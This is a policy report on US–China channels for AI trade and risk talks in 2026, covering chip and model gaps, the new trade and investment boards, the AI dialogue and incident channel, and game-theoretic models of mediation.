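# Mediating bodies between the United States and China for AI development and AI trade

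## The rivalry, the trade in AI and what a mediating body is

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and they trade with each other in the technology they compete over. American companies build the most capable AI models and design the fastest chips. Chinese companies buy some of those chips, give away models that American businesses run, and compete with American firms for customers elsewhere. A mediating body is a standing institution through which two rivals exchange information, settle terms and handle disputes. In 2026 the two governments agreed on several channels that could grow into a mediating body for AI: a Board of Trade, a Board of Investment, a government dialogue on AI and a direct line for warnings about serious incidents.

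### Models and chips in late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and American companies lead in developing them. Late in 2026, the best Chinese models scored about as well across dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into a single Capabilities Index, found that the gap averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from four to fourteen months. The gap may now be growing. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could be as much as nine months.

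China is strongest in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Chinese companies lead this category (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release (CAISI, 2026). Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, which companies sell only as a service, by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index.

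Chinese sources often describe the gap differently. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in a state newspaper, gives a performance gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. That need not contradict the American figures, which measure the lag in months, and two delegations could cite "3 per cent" and "half a year" and both be right. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the leading American model at 166 on Epoch's index in September, so an eight-point gap is about 5 per cent of the score but still four months of progress.

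The gap in chips is far wider. AI companies need computing power, the processing capacity of AI chips, to train a model and then to run it each time a customer uses it. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together. A shortage also limits how many new ideas researchers can try. Epoch AI measures the supply in "H100-equivalents". It divides each chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure of speed in US export rules, by that of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, and then multiplies the result by the number of chips. By this measure, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia about 23 million. Nvidia's total is about 25 times larger because Huawei will make roughly a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power. The comparison leaves out memory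 and software, and Epoch expects Huawei's chips to fall further short in actual use.

China has more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because it also holds foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of seven to one. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at roughly sixteen to one. The two estimates may well cover different chips (those inside a country's borders, say, or those its companies own), and neither is accepted by both governments.

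The large American advantage in chips produces a lead of only half a year in models, for two reasons. First, each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, so even a large difference in chips produces a modest difference in capability. Second, Chinese companies learn from American ones. They reuse methods that American laboratories have already proven, and some train their models on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be thirteen to fourteen months behind without such following. Because that estimate describes a hypothetical case, it deserves less weight than the measured gap.

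### Four kinds of trade

Much of this trade is subject to export controls, which forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules for chips and decides on licence applications.

**Chips and the machines that make them.** Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design chips for sale to Chinese technology groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek. Much of the manufacturing happens outside both countries. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that one Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in American data centres. Most of the restrictions on sales come from Washington. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would permit sales of Nvidia's H200, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider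 licences for chips up to that level case by case, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The bureau tightened its rules in November 2026. Sales can stall even when the US government is willing to allow them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) describes H200 shipments held up by regulatory uncertainty while Beijing promoted domestic chips.

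US controls also cover advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch expects that without these machines, China's leading foundry will be unable to match the density of the newest Taiwanese chips before 2030. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, limits Huawei's production even more today. Smugglers make up part of the shortfall. Epoch's median estimate is that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

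**Rented computing power.** Developers can also rent chips in someone else's data centre and use them remotely, through cloud companies and data-centre operators, including some in third countries. Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips have good reason to rent. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Controls on chip shipments are poorly suited to this trade because no chip crosses the Chinese border. Renting does give regulators an option that selling does not, because the owner can end a lease but cannot recover a chip it has sold. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted new limits on who may use American technology in third-country data centres.

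**Access to models.** American companies mostly sell access to closed models that stay on their own servers. Chinese companies also sell access, but they publish most of their best models for anyone to download. Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase run Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Price explains much of their appeal to American firms. In a test where several models built the same online coffee shop, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99, Moonshot's Kimi K3 $11.91 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max $4.08. An economy model from OpenAI cost $4.35, so American companies also offer cheap models.

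Both the American government and American companies restrict access in the other direction. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 restricted to approved users in the United States (MacCarthy and Schonander). The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of deliberate and aggressive distillation, which copies some of a model's abilities without the owner's consent. American officials have not ruled out banning Chinese models from the United States.

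**Products built on models.** These include chatbots, business software and automated "agents" that carry out tasks for a company. Model developers, or firms that build on someone else's model, sell them to consumers, companies and governments. The United States and China trade little in these products directly. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay by the student Charlie Andrade, observes that the state of relations strongly discourages frontier laboratories on each side from expanding into the other's market, while Chinese laboratories sell to Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Restrictions on these products usually come from the government of the buyer's country, which decides what may operate in its market. A product's origin can be hard to establish. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that sells automated business agents, cut its monthly AI bill from $1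 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax, so its customers buy an American product that runs largely on a Chinese model.

### Mutual dependence

Chinese AI developers still need chips that the United States controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported that Western hardware generated most of DeepSeek's output and that an attempt to use Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that abundant electricity lets China run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks.

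The United States in turn needs Chinese rare earths, a group of metals that go into magnets and many electronic parts. China accounts for roughly 70 per cent of world supply, according to a US Geological Survey figure that Andrade cites. After a round of American restrictions, China cut off rare earths and magnets, and the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume chip sales to restart the shipments. The two governments had no standing institution designed to handle this exchange of access to chips for access to minerals.

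American chipmakers also want the Chinese market. Andrade cites a 2024 report that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell each earned more revenue in China than in the United States. The gap has probably narrowed since then, as China has turned to its own suppliers. Huawei, for example, expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

This dependence lets each government hurt the other, but neither can expect the other to give up what it cares about most. Andrade borrows a test from William Norris, a scholar of economic statecraft. Under this test, pressure works when the target needs the goods more than the seller needs the sale, when the target cannot buy them elsewhere, and when the demand is small enough for the target to concede. Andrade concludes that a decade of American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. That seems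 too strong for advanced AI chips, because Huawei cannot replace Nvidia at anything like the same volume, and Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply. The third condition fails most clearly, because Beijing treats technological self-sufficiency as a national goal and is unlikely to give it up.

### What a mediating body can do

Such a body can do one or more of four things: carry messages between the governments, propose terms that neither wants to suggest first, check disputed facts, and decide disputes. Governments give up very little control by letting a body carry their messages, but a great deal by letting it decide their disputes.

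Institutions combine these functions in different forms:

- A **standing commission** is a permanent body of officials from both sides, with no outside member, that meets to carry out an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to deal with questions about their first arms-control agreements.
- A **third-party mediator** is a state, organisation or person outside the dispute who helps the parties reach terms but cannot impose them. Algeria carried proposals between Washington and Tehran until they settled the hostage crisis in January 1981.
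- **Arbitration** is settlement by a third party whose decision the parties have agreed in advance to accept. The same settlement created the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague, whose awards are binding on both governments.
- An **inspectorate** is a technical body that checks whether the parties are keeping their commitments. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites to verify that states have not diverted material to weapons.

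Algeria's role ended with the crisis, so a third-party mediator counts as a mediating body only if the parties make its role permanent. The forms can also work together. For example, an inspectorate might establish how many chips a data centre holds, and a commission might then debate whether that number breaks an agreement.

### Two jobs that can conflict

A mediating body for AI would have two jobs. One is to keep the rivalry stable, so that an accident, a false suspicion or a sudden cut in supplies does not become a crisis. The other is to steer development and trade by shaping what each country's companies may build and the terms on which chips, computing power, models and products move between the two countries.

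A single chip licence involves both trade and security. IFP, an American policy institute, estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. An H200 has the same peak processing speed as an H100, and a million of them would provide more processing power than all the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026. A trade official would see a large sale and perhaps a way to keep magnets coming, while a security official would see the capacity to train and run models that could find weaknesses in American computer systems. Both are right, and the official who signs the licence has to act on both concerns.

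MacCarthy and Schonander would keep talks on AI risk separate from bargaining over trade. They want the risk talks to be a technical exchange of best practice, with export controls off the table and no deal in which China gets better chips for restraining its open models. If one body handled both subjects, a government could hold back a warning about a dangerous incident until it got the chips it wanted. Even with separate agendas, though, the two subjects would still affect each other. When trade officials grant an export licence, they change the computing power that security officials have to worry about, and if they refuse one, Beijing may stop the next shipment of magnets.

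## The channels the two governments have already opened

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and never held a second round. They resumed talks in 2026, when President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. These meetings produced the Board of Trade, the Board of Investment, a government dialogue on AI and an agreement to set up a direct line for warnings, or incident channel. These four give the governments places to discuss tariffs, investment and AI risk, but as of December 2026 neither government has publicly assigned any of them to settle disputes over chips or models.

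### Geneva, May 2024

For the talks in Geneva, Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, MacCarthy and Schonander write. The conversation moved away from AI risks towards politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The ministries and agencies responsible for science, economic planning, industry and the internet had only a supporting role.

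The governments also wanted different things from the talks. Beijing saw them as one more way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel on safety, misuse and security. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American export controls on AI chips. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in any global AI rules, which the United States did not endorse. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting and agreed on no joint statement or project. Better-matched delegations might have kept the conversation technical for longer, but Beijing would still have wanted to discuss chips.

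Both governments said afterwards that they wanted to continue, and they later agreed to a second round. It never happened, and published accounts only partly explain why. Presidents Biden and Xi last met in Lima in November 2024, where they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump returned to office two months later. According to Geopolitechs, his administration was lukewarm about AI safety talks, and negotiations over AI centred on chips and export controls. The Geneva talks had produced no joint project, so the new administration had no existing work it had to continue.

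### The Beijing summit and the trade negotiators

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed on two new economic bodies, the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment (Beijing often calls them councils), and on government talks about AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the AI talks on 19 May, before the White House had formally announced them. Trump said in a television interview that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also speaking on television, said he expected a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

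The two governments then gave the subject to their trade negotiators. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this was a practical choice because many rounds of consultations had given the trade teams the most regular and stable channel between the two capitals. The analysis also predicted that the choice would pull the AI talks towards export controls and model governance.

In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership committee. Beijing instead chose Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, with Bessent as his counterpart. This fixes part of what went wrong in Geneva, because both men are senior and already negotiate with each other. It does less to bring in technical expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander advised each side to pair senior officials with technical experts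 from the relevant agencies, but it is unclear from the published accounts of the first session whether any experts took part.

That session took place during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, held from 20 to 23 September in New York and Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese Commerce Ministry's announcement, which included almost nothing about the session's content. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, economic officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats.

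### The September agreements

During Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, the two governments made this exchange a named institution. The United States calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The leaders also agreed to set up the incident channel and endorsed the trade negotiators' work. They did not sign a joint text. Each government published its own list of results, and the lists differ in several places.

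| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the AI talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Economic bodies | Board of Trade and Board of Investment | "the Board of Trade and other mechanisms" |
| Tariff plan | Better treatment for $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction | A $30 billion reciprocal reduction, with no mention of non-sensitive goods |
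| Rare earths | Talks continue on American concerns about shortages | No mention |

The two texts are almost the same on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both passages. The three sentences in each create a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", give the date of the next exchange and provide for the incident channel. Neither passage mentions negotiating limits on AI or checking what the other country is doing. Neither specifies who attends, how often the dialogue meets after November or whether it has any staff.

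The difference over the name is partly a matter of courtesy. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and kept "AI" in its own text. The difference would matter more in a binding agreement, because the negotiators would have to specify which systems they meant. "Super intelligence" could mean all AI, as Trump uses it, or only systems far more capable than people, as many researchers use it.

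The White House listed American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals as unresolved, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek summary of the fact sheet. The Chinese list, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives in full, does not mention minerals. Neither list publicly assigns the exchange of chips for minerals to any of the new bodies.

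Both governments' texts call the session planned for November the "next" exchange, which fits the Chinese account of a first session in September, though some news reports called the November session the dialogue's first. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports the Commerce Ministry's statement that the dialogue is part of the economic and trade consultations led by He and Bessent. So the same two men lead both the AI risk talks and the tariff negotiations.

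The two governments have only agreed to create the incident channel, and the White House gave no starting date. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. The Chinese list promises a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces "as soon as possible". An AI incident with military consequences might therefore be handled through either channel or both.

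Bessent has given more detail than the official texts about what the dialogue could cover. He named AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November he added best practices for testing advanced models before their release. China's Foreign Ministry welcomed the dialogue but repeated the position Beijing took in Geneva, that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. This suggests that China may resist making a two-country body the main source of rules.

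### The Board of Trade and its tariff plan

The Board of Trade is the most developed of the new bodies. Its job is to manage trade in non-sensitive goods, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In April, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had said that officials from both countries would choose which products they want to trade. *Why America Inc. should be wary of Trump's latest trade push* (Browne, 2026) reports that Greer had in mind American exports of aircraft, medicines, medical devices and farm products, and Chinese exports of commodities and "low-tech consumer goods". Browne warned that companies would lobby to have their products chosen and that large, well-connected ones would do best. A body that allocated chip licences would face the same lobbying.

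Bessent and Greer lead the American side of the board, and He Lifeng leads the Chinese side. Their deputies prepare proposals and meet at least once a quarter, staff meet "regularly", and the principals meet "whenever necessary". These details come from the board's two pages of working procedures, which the Los Angeles Times opinion article *The U.S. and China created a new 'Trade Board'* (2026) examined in October. The article found no rule on whether both sides must agree to a decision, who sets the agenda or who judges whether a government has kept a promise. Two pages can be enough for a new forum, and the governments may want to keep it flexible, but the board will be of little use in a dispute if it cannot determine whether someone has broken an agreement.

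The board's main project is the "30 billion for 30 billion" plan, under which each government would lower its tariffs on $30 billion worth of the other's goods, or $60 billion in total. These amounts are the value of the goods, not the tax that importers would save. For example, if a tariff on all $30 billion fell from 20 to 10 per cent, importers on that side would save $3 billion.

The plan has moved slowly. In May the two governments agreed in principle to discuss tariff cuts on "$30 billion or more on each side", according to Global Times' *US advances implementation of preliminary outcomes of China-US trade talks*. In September they agreed on recommendations, and the principals approved two lists of products. This apparently happened before the board had formally met, which suggests that the real bargaining still took place in the older trade consultations. Under the board's procedures,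 each country makes the tariff cuts through its own legal process.

The board held its first meeting on 13 November. China's Commerce Ministry called the talks "candid, in-depth and constructive" but reported no agreement, and the tariff plan was still not final, according to The Straits Times' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026). Beijing wants Washington to make the tariff cuts before China buys more American farm goods. Chinese purchases of American farm goods other than soybeans were heading for a seven-year low, although China had promised to buy $17 billion worth a year through 2028. The board has no rule for which government should move first or what happens when each waits for the other.

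An Agriculture Working Group under the board met for the first time in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. Anews reported that officials discussed product regulation, market access and trade, again without announcing a decision. The group lets specialists meet on a narrow subject without waiting for the principals. If the two governments widened the board's mandate, it could add a similar group on chips or AI services.

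AI chips fall outside the tariff plan for now, because chips that need an export licence on security grounds are sensitive goods by any ordinary reading. A tariff cut would also do little to help sell them in China. The importing country charges tariffs, while the main obstacle to selling an advanced Nvidia chip in China is the American export licence requirement. The board could complete its tariff plan without changing how much computing power China can buy.

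### The Board of Investment

The Board of Investment has a broader remit, and less about it is public. Its task is to discuss investment opportunities and obstacles, and to give companies a regular way to raise problems with both governments. In his November speech, Bessent said the board would deal with market access for American companies in China and "increased predictability for Chinese companies", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article describes the board's structure as similar to the Board of Trade's. Public accounts do not make clear who leads it, and no report of a meeting or decision had appeared by early December.

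This board could matter for AI because an American cloud company that opened a data centre in China, or a Chinese laboratory that opened an American subsidiary, would be making an investment as well as selling a service. But neither government has said that the board covers AI companies, and it would have little to do with Chinese open-weight models, which reach American businesses without any investment.

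### Shenzhen and the November exchange

On 16 November, three days after the Board of Trade's first meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Chinese account of the board's meeting lists tariffs and farm trade among the subjects discussed but does not mention chips. So when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the chip dispute had reached them with no lower body clearly responsible for it.

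*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the leaders kept the dispute from spoiling the summit but did not resolve it. The Chinese account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* described both leaders as relying heavily on their personal rapport. Such rapport can calm a crisis quickly, but Trump has two years left in office, and a standing institution would also need to work under his successor.

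By early December, no public record had turned up of a separate, formal session of the AI dialogue in November. Bessent had said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, and The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' own meeting. The two governments may therefore count Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised, or they may have held a session without announcing it or let the date slip. The work Bessent described, comparing methods for testing models, is hardly something two presidents can do at a summit, and there is no public sign that specialists have begun it.

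Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit of major economies at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. We found no published plan for an AI session there. Trade could easily take up the time. The two governments have extended their trade truce only until about 10 January, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues that Beijing needs to spend the weeks before Miami negotiating with the friendlier members of Trump's team and should not restore its controls on rare earths.

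### What the existing bodies cover

The consultations between Bessent and He connect most of these bodies. One small group can move quickly and knows what each side has offered elsewhere. But the arrangement also links AI safety to chip controls, which MacCarthy and Schonander would keep separate. Bessent's department helped draft the November chip controls, so his Chinese counterpart has a reason to raise them whenever the two discuss AI safety. The published mandates still don't provide a separate forum for chips. The Board of Technology Stability would provide one, but it is only a proposal.

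The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Partly covered" means a body's mandate includes the subject, but the body has not published the powers or procedures it would need to deal with the subject.

| Function | Existing body | Position | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of AI incidents | Incident channel | Partly covered | A starting date, a definition of an incident and a list of what each side must report |
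| Rules for AI development | Super Intelligence Dialogue | Partly covered: it can exchange views on risks and testing | A mandate to agree limits and a way to check them |
| Chips and rented computing power | None with a stated mandate; the issue goes to trade negotiators and the leaders | Uncovered | Talks on licences, notice of new controls and a forum that also handles rare earths |
| Access to AI models and services | None with a stated mandate; the Board of Investment may hear some companies' complaints | Uncovered | Terms for market access, security reviews and complaints about distillation |
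| Settling disputes | Board of Trade, for non-sensitive goods only | Partly covered for ordinary trade, uncovered for AI | A decision rule, a way to establish the facts and an agreed response to a breach |

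## When a mediator can help and when it cannot

A new body could fill some of these gaps, but its designers first need to know why the two governments have not settled these questions themselves. Both would lose from a reckless race or a sudden cut in supplies, so some deal that suits both ought to exist. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why states miss such deals and go to war instead. The explanation also applies to other costly conflicts, and it can help designers diagnose a dispute before they choose a remedy.

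### Why rivals miss a deal that suits both

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 in the fighting, whoever wins. The first can expect 0.5 from a war and the second 0.3. Any division that gives the first country between 0.5 and 0.7 would leave both better off than a war. Fearon showed that such a range exists under very broad conditions, so he looked for what keeps governments from agreeing on a division within it or keeping to that agreement.

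One obstacle is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and it has reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan knew better than Russia how well the Japanese army would fight. Announcing this would have been useless because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare. An AI laboratory that wanted to prove its unreleased model can break into foreign networks might similarly have to reveal weaknesses that the other side could then repair.

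The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which both sides may know everything that matters but one will later have a reason to break the deal. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held a stronger Russia to that promise. Fearon argues that a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

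Each government can imagine that it is about to fall behind in AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's causes to AI far more capable than people and argues that the commitment problem is the more serious of the two. The argument rests on theory rather than evidence, but it seems right for any lead that might become permanent.

Chips pose a special version of the commitment problem because they are both the thing in dispute and a source of strength in the next dispute. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. He adds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer sharply increases one side's strength. Companies can sell chips by the thousand and rent out computing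 power by the month, so negotiators can divide a chip deal into small steps more easily than they could divide an island.

Designers can separate the two obstacles by asking whether both governments would keep a deal if each knew everything the other knows. If they would, the obstacle is missing information. If one of them would still cheat, the obstacle is commitment, and better communication alone will not solve it. In a few simpler cases, each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does, and Fearon expects two states to manage this by talking.

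| Problem | Main obstacle | What a body could add |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side wants to mistake an AI accident for an attack | Lack of contact | A direct line |
| Each suspects that the other's unreleased models are further ahead | Private information | Someone to whom both will tell the truth |
| Each would gain by secretly breaking a limit on training | Commitment | Fast detection |
| Chip sales strengthen the buyer in the next negotiation | Commitment | Small steps that the seller can stop |

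### When advice is enough

A mediator with no power can still change what two rivals do. In the 1970s, the game theorist Robert Aumann showed how with correlated equilibrium, in which each player follows private advice because it finds doing so worthwhile. Suppose each government must choose between holding back and racing with its riskiest AI systems. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

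| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Racing together is the worst outcome for both. Each would hold back if it were sure the other would race, but would prefer the other to hold back. If neither side knows who will, the game has a "mixed" equilibrium in which each holds back with a probability of two thirds. Both then race in one case out of nine, and each gets an average payoff of 4.67.

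Now a mediator picks one of the three other outcomes, each with probability 1/3, and tells each government only its own part. A government that hears "race" knows the other has heard "hold back", so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A government that hears "hold back" knows the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Obeying gives it an average of 4 (half of 6 plus half of 2), and racing gives it 3.5 (half of 7 plus half of 0). So both obey, each gets 5 on average, and they never race together.

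The advice works only because it is private. If the mediator publicly told both governments to hold back, each would expect the other to comply and would race, getting 7 instead of 6. A public coin toss to decide who may race would avoid disaster but yield an average of only 4.5 each. The mediator could recommend joint restraint more often, up to half the time, which would raise the average to as much as 5.25. If it did so more than half the time, a government told to hold back would be confident enough of the other's restraint to race.

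No government would let a lottery set its AI policy, but a mediator's advice needs no enforcement when both sides fear a race between them more than they fear falling behind.

Secrecy is just as valuable when rivals do not know each other's strength. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two sides dividing a prize, where each side is either strong or weak and only that side knows which. A strong side would rather fight a weak one than accept half the prize, so a weak side wants to appear strong.

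In a worked example, a conflict destroys a fifth of the prize, each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a strong side wins four fifths of what remains from a weak one. An offer of half each would fail whenever either side was strong, which is three times out of four. Under the model's formulas, the lowest achievable risk of conflict is about 21 per cent if the two sides exchange honest statements directly, and 14 per cent if they use a mediator.

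The mediator gets there by hearing each side in private and then choosing an offer:

- If both are weak, it proposes half each.
- If one is strong, it proposes 64 per cent for the strong side about seven times out of ten, and half each otherwise.
- If both are strong, it proposes half each three times out of seven. In the other four it walks away, and conflict follows.

A strong side that receives an offer of half cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak, so it accepts. A weak side can risk admitting its weakness to the mediator because its opponent may never find out. Even an arbitrator with the power to impose a settlement would do no better than 14 per cent.

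The mediator's readiness to quit matters as much as its discretion because it discourages a weak side from claiming to be strong. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. This is a problem for a permanent institution because its staff will usually want to keep the talks going.

The boards and dialogue set up in 2026 include only American and Chinese officials. Each side hears everything the other says there, so in this model they count as direct talks. A standing commission may be enough for coordination, but the two countries need an outsider to get the benefit of confidential mediation.

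An outside mediator can help with only some kinds of secret. Hörner and colleagues found that a mediator helps when each side's chance of winning is hidden. Fey and Ramsay, political scientists at Rochester and Princeton, found that a mediator gives no advantage when the hidden fact is how much a conflict would cost each side. Similarly, in Fearon's model, letting a state talk about its willingness to fight before bargaining does not change the risk of war. A mediator could therefore do more about suspicions over an unreleased AI model than about uncertainty over how long each country would tolerate a shortage of chips or magnets.

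Hörner and colleagues assume a neutral mediator with no information of its own. They note, crediting the political scientist Andrew Kydd, that some bias may help when the mediator does have information to pass on. By this reasoning, a mediator who wants only peace will tell each side that its opponent is strong, whether or not that is true, so neither side has reason to listen. A government is more likely to believe advice to concede when it comes from a friend. Washington might doubt a neutral state's assurance about a Chinese model but believe the same assurance from an ally.

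### When racing always pays

Advice fails in a second game, where each government does better by racing whatever the other does.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country gets two more points by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by racing and 5 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for China. Both governments will therefore ignore a mediator who recommends restraint, in public or in private, even though both would prefer 5 each to 2 each.

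In the second game, unlike the first, falling behind is worse than racing together. Which game the two countries are in therefore depends partly on what their leaders believe about the dangers of AI. If evidence persuaded both that racing together was worse than falling behind, the second game would turn into the first and advice could begin to work. That is a reason for a dialogue to start with risks, even if it has no mandate to set limits.

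If the beliefs stay as they are, restraint is possible only if the game is repeated. Suppose the governments play the second game every quarter. Each promises to hold back as long as the other does, and to race permanently once it detects cheating. Let *d* be the weight a government puts on the next quarter compared with this one, and *k* the number of quarters it takes to detect cheating.

Permanent restraint is worth 5 every quarter, or 5/(1 − *d*) in total. A cheat gets 7 for *k* quarters and 2 after that, for a total of [7(1 − *d*^*k*) + 2*d*^*k*]/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when 5 ≥ 7 − 5*d*^*k*, which simplifies to:

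*d*^*k* ≥ 0.4

With *d* = 0.8, restraint is worth 25. Cheating that stays hidden for four quarters is worth 24.8, so restraint is still the better choice. If the cheating stays hidden for five quarters, it is worth 26.8 and the agreement fails.

| Weight on the next quarter (*d*) | Longest detection time at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 quarter |
| 0.7 | 2 quarters |
| 0.8 | 4 quarters |
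| 0.9 | 8 quarters |

A mediating body helps in this game by shortening *k*, for example through inspections of data centres. For this it needs people who can establish facts quickly, which is a different skill from carrying proposals between capitals. The weight *d* depends partly on a government's patience, but it also falls when the government thinks the agreement may soon collapse for other reasons, such as an election or a quarrel over Taiwan.

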